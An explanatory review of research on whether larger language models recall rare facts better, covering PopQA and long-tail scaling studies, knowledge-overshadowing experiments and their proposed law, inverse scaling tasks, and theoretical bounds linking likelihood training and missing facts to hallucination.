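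The correlations also cover facts with anywhere from a few documents to more than 100,000, and agreement over that whole range can hide disagreement among the rarest facts. For example, *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compared Wikipedia page views with how often names appear in the training text of the OLMo-3 models. The average rank correlation was 0.76 across 2,000 common and rare entities but only 0.10 among the rare half. The correlations between text collections may also be weaker for the rarest facts, which are the ones a new source would need to supply.

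More text need not have the same lopsided mix as the web. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) expanded Wikipedia into 1 trillion tokens of training text, hundreds of times its original length, and trained a model on it for four passes, together with another trillion tokens of ordinary text. The model's score on SimpleQA, a test of hard-to-recall facts, rose from 7.2% to 23.5%, higher than that of the much larger Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. This doesn't directly contradict Kandpal and colleagues, who were discussing ordinary web text, but it shows that a model can learn many more rare facts without growing.

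### PopQA and the case that scale helps mostly with popular subjects

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) concluded that scaling mainly improves memory for popular facts and "fails to appreciably improve memorization of factual knowledge in the long tail".

Their evidence came mostly from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions they built for the purpose. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into questions with templates for 16 relations, such as "Who was the director of [film]?" They measured popularity by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, because counting names in training text would have taken a lot of computation and GPT-3's training text was not public.

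Larger models did better overall, with 25% correct for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model and 35% for GPT-3. Most of the improvement came from popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, accuracy was 15% for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, 16% at 20 billion and 19% for davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that probably has around 175 billion parameters. (The paper's introduction gives 16% for the first of these.)

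The rise from 15% to 19% is small but very unlikely to be chance, because with 4,000 questions each score has a sampling error of about 0.6 points. The step from 15% to 16% could be chance. The overall rise is 2.7 points per tenfold increase in size. At that rate, accuracy would not reach 60% until about 10²⁶ parameters, which mostly shows how unreliable such extrapolations are.

The test may understate the gain from model size. Mallen and colleagues gave the GPT-Neo models 15 solved examples in each prompt but gave GPT-3, the largest model, none to save money, which may have lowered its score. GPT-3 also had different training data.

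Models can also guess some of the answers. Mallen and colleagues found that models often answer "red" when asked for a color and can often work out a country from the subject's name. If models could correctly guess the answers to 12% of the least popular questions, the share of the remaining questions that they answered from memory would have risen from about 3% to 8%.

Another of their experiments suggests that increasing model size did extend recall to less popular subjects. For each relation, they looked for the popularity below which a model did better with a retrieved Wikipedia passage than from memory alone. The smaller models did best when they used a passage for almost every question, while davinci-003, with one of the search methods, did best when it used one for only 40%. Mallen and colleagues accept that scaling lowers the popularity a subject needs for reliable recall, but they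 claim that scaling to a practical size won't lower it enough to cover much of the long tail of less popular subjects.

Later results on PopQA suggest that training data matters among models of similar size. Gottesman and colleagues compared several models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. Scores ranged from 66% to 74% on questions whose subject and answer often appear together, and from 7.4% to 14.9% on the whole test, where rare facts dominate. Their own model, trained on at most 21.6 billion tokens, had the lowest overall score, 7.4%. OLMo-2-1B, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, scored 13.9%. Gottesman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to rare facts. The models differ in other ways too, but the result is evidence against the idea that more training text does little to improve accuracy on rare facts.

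### Why the two studies disagree

The two groups knew of each other's work. Mallen and colleagues suggested that earlier studies had found large benefits from scale because their questions were mostly about popular entities. Kandpal and colleagues replied that they had found scaling "highly beneficial" for long-tail questions. The designs differ in several ways:

| | Kandpal and colleagues | Mallen and colleagues |
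| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure of frequency | Training documents that mention both the question and answer entities | Monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page |
| Rare questions | Those with 1 to 99 documents | The 4,000 least popular of about 14,000 |
| Main comparison of sizes | BLOOM, one family with shared training text | GPT-Neo and GPT-3, with different text and prompts |
| Description of the gain | Straight-line fit to log size | Percentage points |

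Page views are an uncertain stand-in for document counts. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between the popularity of 525 concepts and their frequency in the Pile. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), the correlation between page views and mentions in a sample of Wikipedia articles is only 0.35. The least popular questions in PopQA therefore probably include some well-documented facts. If larger models improve most on well-documented facts, including some in the rare group should make its gain look larger, so this alone can't explain why the gain is small.

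The rarity of the facts is a better explanation. Kandpal and colleagues excluded facts with no relevant documents and included facts with as many as 99. PopQA has no such lower limit, so its least popular questions may include many facts that the training text barely mentions or leaves out. If larger models learn the more frequent rare facts first, size would help more on Kandpal and colleagues' questions than on PopQA's. A capacity limit would produce this pattern, but so would better learning from a handful of examples.

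The measured gains are also more similar than the wording suggests. BLOOM-176B is 6.75 tenfold increases short of the 10¹⁸ parameters at which the fitted line reaches human accuracy. If its accuracy on rare facts was 40 to 60 points below the human level, the line rises by 6 to 9 points per tenfold increase. Mallen and colleagues' figures give a rise of 2.7 points, so both slopes are positive but shallow. A rise from 5% to 20% quadruples the number of correct answers but still leaves four in five answers wrong, so "highly beneficial" and "not enough" can both be fair.

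Later writers sometimes merge the two findings. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites Kandpal and colleagues in a passage stating that the gains from scale concentrate on high-frequency facts. That is closer to what Mallen and colleagues concluded, since Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts improved steadily with scale and doubted only that it improved fast enough.

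Neither group counted how many of the wrong answers were more frequent alternatives to the correct answer, so their results don't show whether larger models are more likely to give the common answer when they are wrong.

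## Experiments reporting that larger models overshadow rare conditions more

Such answers are easier to count when the training data are built for the purpose. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* used data built this way and concluded that larger models give the common wrong answer more often. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same group, turned that conclusion into a formula. (This group is different from Zhang, Li and Wu.) The two papers contain good evidence that imbalance in the data causes overshadowing, but their evidence on model size is much weaker. It comes mostly from comparing different model families, and the effect is small and irregular in the one family tested at five sizes.

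### How the experiments work

In one test's training data, the question "Where was this event location?" is followed by one of six events. The answer is "Dubai" for five of them, such as Leonardo Balada accepting a job and moving to Paris, and "Istanbul" for the sixth, Majorette moving its headquarters from Paris to London. The answers are arbitrary, so a model can't work them out or recall them from earlier training.

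Here the question is the shared text and the event is the distinguishing text. "Dubai" is the common answer and "Istanbul" the rare one. The training data has five examples with the common answer for every one with the rare answer, so the imbalance ratio is 5:1. If the model answers "Dubai" for Majorette, the common answer has overshadowed the rare one.

The six statements appear equally often, and only the answer "Dubai" is more frequent. The experiments therefore measure competition from a common answer and show little about how often a fact must appear in training for a model to learn it.

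The main measure is the relative hallucination rate:

R = HR / RR

HR is the share of rare questions to which the model gives the common answer, and RR is the share of common questions to which it correctly gives that answer. R is HR divided by RR, so a model that answers "Dubai" to 90% of the Dubai questions and 45% of the Istanbul questions has an R of 50%. Dividing by RR corrects for models that have barely learned the common answer. However, a model with rates of 60% and 30% has the same R even though it makes fewer of these errors.

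A model that ignores the event has an R of 100% at any imbalance ratio, because it treats both kinds of question alike. A model that has learned all the statements has an R of 0%. Values in between don't determine rare-fact accuracy, because a model that doesn't answer "Dubai" may still answer "Cairo".

### The results and the proposed law

In the 2024 paper, the researchers fine-tuned five models on questions about the times and places of invented events, people's genders, and negated statements. The table gives R for the first two tasks.

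| Model | Parameters | Time, 10:1 | Time, 100:1 | Location, 10:1 | Location, 100:1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 410 million | 16.5% | 26.3% | 30.4% | 60.0% |
| Phi-2 | 2.8 billion | 23.1% | 50.1% | 32.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 24.0% | 45.9% | 28.8% | 76.0% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 36.6% | 59.4% | 49.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 45.7% | 70.5% | 51.2% | 74.4% |

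R rises with imbalance in every row. It is usually highest for the 7-billion-parameter models, which the researchers took as a sign of inverse scaling, meaning that performance gets worse as models grow.

Their 2025 law has three parts, one for each variable:

- R(P) = α · log(P / P_c), where P is the imbalance ratio, which they call relative popularity.
- R(L) = β · log(L / L_c), where L is the length of the shared and distinguishing text together, divided by the length of the distinguishing text.
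- R(S) = γ · log(S / S_c), where S is the number of parameters.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate L with the phrase "A famous singer in North Korea is". The distinguishing word is "singer" and the other six words are shared, so L is 7. The constants α, β and γ set how steeply R rises, and P_c, L_c and S_c are the values at which the predicted rate is zero. If the law for size were right, each tenfold increase in parameters would add the same number of points to R.

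They attribute the effect of size to compression. A larger model is better at finding patterns that cover many examples, such as "this question leads to Dubai". They argue that it absorbs the distinguishing text into that pattern, so its prediction for Majorette moves closer to the one it would make from the question alone.

The researchers offer some indirect evidence for this. In the 2024 experiments, they measured how closely the adjustments from different training examples agree, which is one indicator of how well a model generalises. R rose with this agreement as they varied the imbalance and the length of the text. Stronger weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small to improve generalisation, also raised R. Neither result tests whether a larger model compresses rare statements more than a smaller one.

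### Comparing sizes within one family

The rise from 16.5% for Pythia to 45.7% for Llama-2 may not be due to size alone, because the two models also differ in design and earlier training. Llama-2 and Mistral have the same number of parameters, but their rates on the time questions differ by 9 points at 10:1 and 11 points at 100:1. GPT-J has twice as many parameters as Phi-2, yet its rate is lower in six of the eight comparisons on time and location.

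In a better test, researchers trained five sizes of Pythia, whose models share a design, on synthetic statements made of random tokens. The last row of the table gives the slope of a line fitted to the five values in each column.

| Pythia size | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160 million | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| 410 million | 57.4% | 76.3% | 88.8% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
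| 1 billion | 38.9% | 80.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
| 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 71.1% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% | 82.1% |
| Points per tenfold increase in size | +11.6 | +5.9 | −3.4 | −2.6 | +2.9 |

The average hardly changes from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters and then rises by about 4 points. At 50:1 and 100:1, the largest model has a lower rate than the smallest. Increasing the imbalance from 10:1 to 100:1 raises the average rate of the five models by 39 points, from 54.5% to 93.7%, which is about 13 times the fitted effect of a tenfold increase in size.

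The 10:1 column best supports the researchers' claim, although the 1-billion-parameter model has the lowest rate in it. Zhang and colleagues measured their 2025 size curve at 5:1, where rates have even more room to rise. Larger models may therefore overshadow rare conditions more when the imbalance is mild, which would be a narrower finding than a general law.

Differences between model families are at least as large as the effect of size. Phi-2 averages 88.7% on the synthetic statements, while the Pythia model of the same size averages 82.1% and GPT-J, which is twice as large, averages 88.8%. The 2025 size curve combines all of these families, so a line fitted to it partly reflects the difference between Pythia and the others.

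Other comparisons within a model family give mixed results. In the 2024 paper, average R on the time questions rises from 21.0% for Pythia with 410 million parameters to 23.6% with 1 billion, but on the location questions it falls from 41.7% to 36.5%. On questions about celebrities, Llama-2's hallucination rate is 82.7% with 7 billion parameters and 86.1% with 13 billion. This increase supports the researchers' claim, but the comparison covers only two sizes.

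The same paper gives two sets of synthetic results. In the tables on detecting and reducing overshadowing, Phi-2 averages 43.2% instead of 88.7%, and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia averages 35.1% instead of 78.4%. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is far larger than the effect of going from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

### Training settings that changed with size

The appendices of both papers list a batch size of 16 for Pythia and Phi-2, and 1 for GPT-J, Mistral and Llama-2. The batch size is the number of examples a model processes before each time its parameters are adjusted. With the same data and number of passes, the larger models therefore received 16 times as many adjustments, each based on a single statement. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was the same for all the models.

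This could push R in either direction. More adjustments give a model more chances to learn the rare statements. But with a batch size of 1 and an imbalance of 100:1, many adjustments towards the common answer follow each one towards the rare answer, and they may partly undo it. The setting differs between the smaller and larger models, so the results can't separate its effect from that of size.

It is also unclear whether the models in the February 2025 preprint were trained from scratch or fine-tuned from their released versions. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues describe pretraining each model from scratch until it converged, on more than 19.6 million tokens, though their table of datasets lists 1.96 million. In the appendix, they give settings for fine-tuning, with 40 passes over the data, and describe the work on Llama-2 as fine-tuning on the synthetic dataset. If the models were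 fine-tuned from their released versions, those on the size curve differ in the earlier training their developers gave them as well as in size.

The small number of test questions also limits the natural-language results. For each imbalance ratio in each task, Zhang and colleagues built ten sets, each with one rare statement. If the true rate is near 50%, a sample of ten has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. They averaged five training runs, which reduces the noise from training but not from having only ten rare statements. The synthetic data have less of this sampling noise because there are 100 sets per ratio.

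### What the law predicts outside the measured range

The law has to fail once R reaches 100%, as does the straight line fitted to BLOOM's accuracy once accuracy reaches 100%. R could exceed 100% only if a model gave the common answer more often to the rare questions than to the common ones. Llama-2 and Mistral already have an R of 100% on the synthetic statements at 100:1, so larger models can't continue the trend there.

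On the time questions, the 10:1 rate is 16.5% for Pythia at 410 million parameters and 45.7% for Llama-2 at 7 billion. A logarithmic line through these two points rises by about 24 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. It falls to 0% at about 80 million parameters and reaches 100% at about 1.4 trillion, which is smaller than Li's rough estimate for the best models of 2026. Since a rate can't pass those limits, the law at best describes the middle of an S-shaped curve.

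The effect of imbalance already levels off in the Pythia results. The average rate rises by 13 points between 25:1 and 50:1 but by only 4 points between 50:1 and 100:1, although both steps double the ratio and should add the same amount.

Zhang and colleagues tested the law on new cases by fitting it to the synthetic results and using it to predict R for models fine-tuned on natural-language tasks. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, which is 4 percentage points when the rate is 50%. Such accurate predictions on new tasks support the idea that imbalance and length affect different tasks in similar ways.

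It is weaker support for an effect of size. Predicting 79% for all five Pythia models in the 2024 table would give an average error of less than 2%, so an error of 8% is compatible with size having no effect. The accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the earlier results. At 10:1, Llama-2 had an R of 45.7% on time, 51.2% on location, 57.8% on gender, 72.7% on negation and 78.5% on synthetic statements. One formula with fixed constants gives the same rate for all five unless the texts differ enough in length to explain the spread.

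### The generalisation bound

Both papers include a mathematical argument for why overshadowing occurs. It is a generalisation bound, an upper limit on the error a model will make on new examples like those it trained on. In simplified notation, the bound for common statements is

error on new statements ≲ training error + 2μC + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

Here *m* is the number of common statements in the training data, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. *C* is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models of this kind can fit random labels. The factor μ measures how sensitive the training penalty is to changes in the model's output, and in the derivation it shrinks as the shared text gets longer.

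The last term shows the effect of popularity. With δ at 5%, it is 0.39 for 10 common statements and 0.12 for 100. A larger number of common statements, or longer shared text, therefore lowers the limit on the error for common statements. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model generalises better as a result, and that it applies what it learned from the common statements to the rare ones.

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound. It could enter through *C*, but the derivation treats everything except *m* and the length as constant. A larger network can usually fit random labels at least as well as a smaller one, so letting *C* vary would normally raise the limit and predict worse generalisation for larger models. That is the opposite of the researchers' explanation. (Bounds of this kind are often too loose to predict how large networks behave, so this isn't good evidence that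 size reduces overshadowing either.)

The bound also applies only to the common statements. A model can generalise perfectly from the Dubai events and still retain the link between Majorette and Istanbul. Deriving overshadowing would require showing that learning the common pattern makes the rare answer harder to retain.

### Whether the models had seen the test questions

The models were apparently tested on statements from their own training data. The researchers define RR as the rate at which a model correctly memorises the common samples, and they stress in the 2024 paper that overshadowing occurs even when the rare sequence is in the training data. The test statements also had to come from the training data because the answers are arbitrary, and a model could not infer that an unseen event belongs with Istanbul.

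When a model answers "Dubai" for a statement it was trained on, it hasn't yet learned the statement, or has learned it too weakly to outweigh the common answer. A model can reach the lowest possible training penalty only by answering all six statements correctly, so an R near 100% shows that training stopped well short of that point. For an unseen event, "Dubai" would be the sensible guess, and a high R would show only that the model had learned how common each answer is.

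Zhang and colleagues point out that their law resembles earlier findings on memorisation, where the amount a model memorises rises with the logarithm of its size. According to the summary of that work in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), a model ten times larger memorised roughly 19% more of the training data and reproduced more at every level of repetition. If larger models also memorise more of the statements that appear only once, they should recall more of the rare answers, which is in tension with the claim that they overshadow rare conditions more.

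Zhang and colleagues' method for reducing overshadowing provides some evidence that models store rare answers they don't output. The method compares the model's predictions with and without the distinguishing text, and favors the answer whose probability that text raises most. Suppose the distinguishing text is an event, and the model gives "Dubai" a probability of 90% and "Istanbul" 5% without it, but 60% and 30% with it. Including the event multiplies the probability of "Istanbul" by six and lowers that of "Dubai", so the method chooses "Istanbul".

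On synthetic questions, this raised exact-match accuracy from 20.8% to 46.8% for Llama-2 and from 21.6% to 49.5% for Mistral. A model that ignored the distinguishing text would give the same predictions with and without it, leaving the method no difference to use. These models had therefore probably learned something useful about the rare answer for about a quarter of the questions, but the common answer outweighed it. This fits the likelihood-training explanation better than a simple lack of capacity, although the test covers only 7-billion-parameter models.

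### A replication that followed training over time

If the errors come from incomplete learning, the effect of model size should depend on when training stops. Huang, Yan and colleagues found this in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), which reports the closest replication of the synthetic experiment. They trained Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters from scratch, all with the same batch size and learning rate. After every pass through the data, they measured R on 500 common and 500 rare questions.

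R often rose to nearly 100% early in training and later fell to 0%. At an imbalance of 5:1, the larger models reached the high rates sooner, as the compression account would predict, but they also stayed there for less time and recovered faster. The same pair of models can therefore support opposite conclusions, as in this invented example:

| Passes through the data | R, small model | R, large model |
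| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 30% | 95% |
| 10 | 98% | 60% |
| 40 | 20% | 0% |

Someone who stopped after two passes would find that larger models overshadow more, and someone who stopped after ten would find the reverse.

Huang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to changes in how much of the training penalty comes from rare statements. Early on, the model gets everything wrong, and most of the penalty comes from the common statements because there are more of them, so the model learns the common answer first. Once it has learned that answer, the rare statements account for most of the remaining penalty, and training begins to favor them. Larger models pass through both stages more quickly.

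Huang and colleagues also found that recovery was faster at a higher ratio of common to rare statements. This seems to contradict the 2024 and 2025 papers, but Huang and colleagues kept the total amount of text fixed, so a higher ratio left fewer rare statements to learn. With 2.6 million tokens and six tokens per statement, there are about 72,000 rare statements at 5:1 and 4,300 at 100:1.

The amount of training makes it plausible, though not certain, that the earlier experiments stopped too soon. Zhang and colleagues list 11,800 synthetic statements. Forty passes through them with a batch size of 16 amount to at most 29,500 adjustments, about as many as Huang and colleagues' models received in a single pass through the 2.6-million-token dataset. The two totals aren't directly comparable, however, because each rare statement appeared up to 40 times in the earlier experiments.

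Recovery in these small experiments doesn't guarantee recovery in commercial models. Huang and colleagues found that recovery was slower with larger datasets, and slower still when they fine-tuned on natural language. They suspect that ordinary pretraining on enormous, varied text often ends before the model has fully learned the rare statements. Real training also mixes facts with every degree of imbalance, so some may have recovered while overshadowing is still near its peak for others. In other controlled training runs, larger models did better on rare facts.

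### Memo Trap and inverse scaling

The researchers cite Memo Trap as a precedent for larger models doing worse. It was one of 11 winning tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran to find problems on which larger models perform worse. In one of its 936 examples, the prompt is an instruction to write a quote that ends in "heavy", followed by "Absence makes the heart grow". The model has to choose between "heavy" and "fonder".

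Most model series did steadily worse as they grew. GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model tested. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more strongly on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. They use "larger" to mean trained with more computation, whether through more parameters or more text, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count. In the series they followed during training, accuracy in the larger models first rose and then fell.

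Memo Trap shows that a model can write a very common phrase instead of the less common one it was asked for, but it doesn't test memory for rare facts. The correct word is in the prompt, so the model only needs to follow the instruction. A larger model could fail more often because it has memorized the proverb better, and still answer more questions correctly about obscure people and places.

The trend also partly reversed in the largest models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models, from 1 billion to 540 billion parameters. On six of the 11 tasks, including Memo Trap, performance fell and then rose again at the largest sizes. They suggest that medium-sized models become good at an easier, distracting task (in Memo Trap, completing the proverb), and that larger ones learn to ignore it. On Memo Trap the recovery was modest, and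 the largest model still did worse than the smallest.

Prompting helped more. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example with its reasoning to the prompt, accuracy on Memo Trap improved in all models with at least 8 billion parameters, although it dipped slightly at the largest size. The models' parameters were the same in both tests, which suggests that many failures came from how the models responded to the prompt.

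Smaller open models released after GPT-4 also scored poorly on the proverb questions. Zhang and colleagues report exact-match scores of 28.8% for Llama-2 and 31.3% for Mistral, both with 7 billion parameters. Prompting them to reason step by step raised the scores only to 30.1% and 35.2%, while the method that compares predictions with and without the distinguishing text raised them to 41.9% and 42.5%. These scores come from written answers instead of a choice between two options and cover only one size of each model family, so they can't be used to extend the earlier curves.

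TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, is a closer precedent for factual errors. McKenzie and colleagues cite it as a case where larger models were less likely to answer correctly because they had become better at imitating popular false beliefs. But Wei and colleagues list it among the tasks on which performance had already been seen to recover at larger sizes, and McKenzie and colleagues note that training on human preferences had reversed similar trends.

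Researchers still report inverse scaling in newer models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems on which larger versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral do worse than smaller ones. They make up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark and test reasoning, reading and general knowledge, not rare facts in particular. The reported effect on these problems is very large, partly because they were selected for larger models doing worse on them.

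## What training on likelihood implies about rare facts

The preference for common answers is not a fundamental property of likelihood training, contrary to the 2024 overshadowing paper. Likelihood training favors the best prediction for each question, and the common answer is not the best prediction for the rare question.

### Where the loss is lowest

Take the question "Where was this event location?" at an imbalance of 100:1. A hundred events lead to "Dubai", and one, Majorette's move, leads to "Istanbul". Let *a* be the probability that the model gives "Dubai" after each common event, and *b* the probability that it gives "Istanbul" after Majorette's move. The average loss per example is

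loss = −(100 · ln *a* + ln *b*) / 101

A model that can tell the events apart can set *a* and *b* separately. The loss then reaches its minimum of zero when both equal 1, which means every answer is right. Whether the ratio is 2:1 or a million to one, it affects how much each term counts but not where the minimum lies, because raising *b* always lowers the loss and doesn't require lowering *a*.

Most text leaves some doubt about the next token. If *p* is the distribution of tokens that follow a given context in the data, and *q* is the model's prediction, then

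average loss = H(*p*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

H(*p*), the entropy, is the uncertainty in the text itself and is the same for every model. KL(*p* ‖ *q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from the data; it is never negative and is zero only when the two match. The best possible model therefore reproduces how often each continuation follows the full context, which includes the word "Majorette". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that such a model would make no factual errors if the text contained none, but learning it would take a prohibitive amount of data.

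The argument fails for a model that can't tell the contexts apart. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. A modern language model processes the whole question, so this limitation doesn't explain why it would confuse Majorette with the other events.

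### Why the error costs so little

Now suppose a model ignores the event and gives the same prediction for all 101 questions. Its loss is lowest when it assigns a probability of 100/101 to "Dubai" and 1/101 to "Istanbul". The calculation below uses natural logarithms, so the loss is in nats.

- Each "Dubai" example costs −ln(100/101) = 0.00995 nats, or 0.995 for all 100.
- The "Istanbul" example costs −ln(1/101) = 4.615 nats.
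- The total is 5.610 nats, which is 0.056 per example.

With two common examples for each rare one, the loss is −ln(2/3) = 0.405 nats on each common example and −ln(1/3) = 1.099 nats on the rare one. The total is 1.910 nats, or 0.64 per example. A model that tells the events apart can bring the loss to zero in both cases, so learning the distinction can reduce the loss by at most these amounts.

| Imbalance ratio | Probability given to the rare answer | Cost per example (nats) | Cost per rare example (nats) |
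| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2:1 | 33.3% | 0.637 | 1.91 |
| 5:1 | 16.7% | 0.451 | 2.70 |
| 10:1 | 9.1% | 0.305 | 3.35 |
| 100:1 | 1.0% | 0.056 | 5.61 |
| 1,000:1 | 0.1% | 0.008 | 7.91 |

As the imbalance grows, ignoring the event adds less loss on average across all examples but more on each rare one. For example, it adds more loss on each Majorette statement at 100:1 than at 2:1. The pressure to learn the distinction is weak only because that statement makes up so little of the text.

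A model can also achieve most of the possible reduction in loss while still ranking the wrong answer first. If it has learned the common events perfectly and, for Majorette, assigns 60% to "Dubai" and 40% to the correct answer, "Istanbul", its average loss at 100:1 is only 0.009 nats, which is 84% below the original loss.

A simple calculation shows how much training the correction might take. Let *z* be the log-odds of "Istanbul" against "Dubai" for Majorette. Under cross-entropy loss, each exposure to the statement raises *z* in proportion to 1 − *b*, the probability still missing from the right answer. If the step size is *s* and nothing else affects *z*, adding up the steps gives

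increase in (*z* + e^*z*) = *s* · number of exposures

A model that ignores the event starts at *z* = −4.6 at 100:1 and at *z* = −0.7 at 2:1. With *s* = 0.1, it needs about 56 exposures to make the two answers equally likely at 100:1 and 12 at 2:1. But only one example in 101 is an exposure at 100:1, so the model has to process about 5,650 examples, compared with 36 at 2:1. In real networks, examples also interfere with each other, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, the rare answer becomes more likely than the common one at every ratio if training lasts long enough.

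The same formula implies that if one fact appears 100 times as often as another, its log-odds stay higher by about ln 100 = 4.6, however long training lasts. Both probabilities approach 1, so the model answers questions about both facts correctly, but it remains more confident about the more frequent one.

### When the model runs out of room

Learning distinctions that rarely come up reduces the loss very little, so a model without enough capacity mostly drops them first. Controlled training runs have measured roughly where the cutoff falls. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, add that random facts compete for capacity with grammar and reasoning, which get priority because they reduce the loss more.

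One might expect a model to be unsure about whatever it had no room to store. Guo and Li proved that, in a simplified setting, the best use of limited memory produces confident errors instead. Their model has to judge whether statements are true. The true ones are random, and false ones vastly outnumber them. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the best strategy is to give all true statements the same high confidence, give a fraction *h* of the false ones exactly that confidence too, and give the rest zero. The memory needed is

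bits per fact = log₂(1/*h*)

With 2 bits per fact, the model accepts 25% of the false statements, with 4 bits 6%, and with 10 bits 0.1%. Each extra bit halves the errors, so more capacity greatly reduces them but never eliminates them. A confidence threshold can't filter out the remaining errors, because the model gives the false statements it accepts the same confidence as true ones.

Small transformers trained on 15,145 random strings came close to this limit, with about 12% more information than the minimum for their error rates. A 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, fine-tuned on 10,000 random or real book identifiers, was within 14% to 22% of the limit. These experiments show that a shortage of memory is enough to cause confident errors, even with perfect data. Because all the facts were equally frequent, the experiments can't show whether a common answer displaces a rare one.

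### Facts missing from the training text

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that coverage gaps set a lower bound on the rate at which a model generates false statements. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 · *F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

*n* is the number of training documents, *F* is the number of true statements, and *H* is the number of plausible false ones. The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. Miscalibration is how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies when statements it gives similar probabilities are grouped together.

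The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples, contain no errors and state at most one fact each. It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. The model generates statements without being given a question.

The reasoning starts from the Good–Turing estimate. If 20% of the observations in a sample are things seen exactly once, the next observation has about a 20% chance of being something new. A well-calibrated model therefore gives about 20% of its probability to statements that weren't in its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

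Kalai and colleagues extended the bound in 2025 to models that answer questions and can decline to answer:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

In this version *s* is the singleton rate, the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. *W* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and *δ* is a weaker measure of miscalibration. Birthdays have 364 wrong answers. With 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% − *δ*, or 18.0% − *δ*. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a perfectly calibrated model can do about this well, with an error rate of at most 20.1% for the same numbers. (The 2023 formula is uninformative for birthdays, because its third term alone would subtract 82 percentage points.)

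Minimizing cross-entropy loss keeps *δ* small. Kalai and colleagues show that *δ* equals the slope of the loss when all the probabilities above a certain threshold are scaled up or down together. If the slope isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so training hasn't reached a minimum. This applies to models straight after pretraining, but later training can change *δ*. For example, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

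A model could perfectly recall every fact that appears once in its training data without violating the bound, which uses those facts only to estimate how many facts are missing from the data. Kalai and Vempala stress that there is no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear more than once, such as references to published articles, and suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause of those errors.

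The singleton rate is also the share of all mentions that come from facts mentioned only once. In the earlier example of 100,000 facts that follow Zipf's law, about a third of the facts appear once, if counts are rounded to whole mentions, but they make up only about 3% of all mentions. The bound would be roughly 3% if users asked about each fact as often as the text mentions it. Users who ask mostly about obscure facts could see a far higher error rate.

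When a fact is missing from the training text, the training objective can favor common answers. The 2025 theorem assumes that all possible answers are equally likely, which is roughly true of birthdays but not of birthplaces. If the training text contains no information about where someone was born, but 8% of similar people in it were born in London and no other city has a larger share, the prediction with the lowest expected loss gives London a probability of 8%. London is then the most probable answer for everyone in that group. A larger model may pick up better clues, such as names, but it can't recover a birthplace that the text doesn't contain or imply.

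### Tests of the bound and replies to it

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship with film records that listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 records at a time. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This increase supports the theory, and the slope is below one partly because miscalibration rose too. But because a bigram model uses only the previous item, it can join the start of one true record to the end of another. Some of the false records probably came from this limitation rather than from missing facts.

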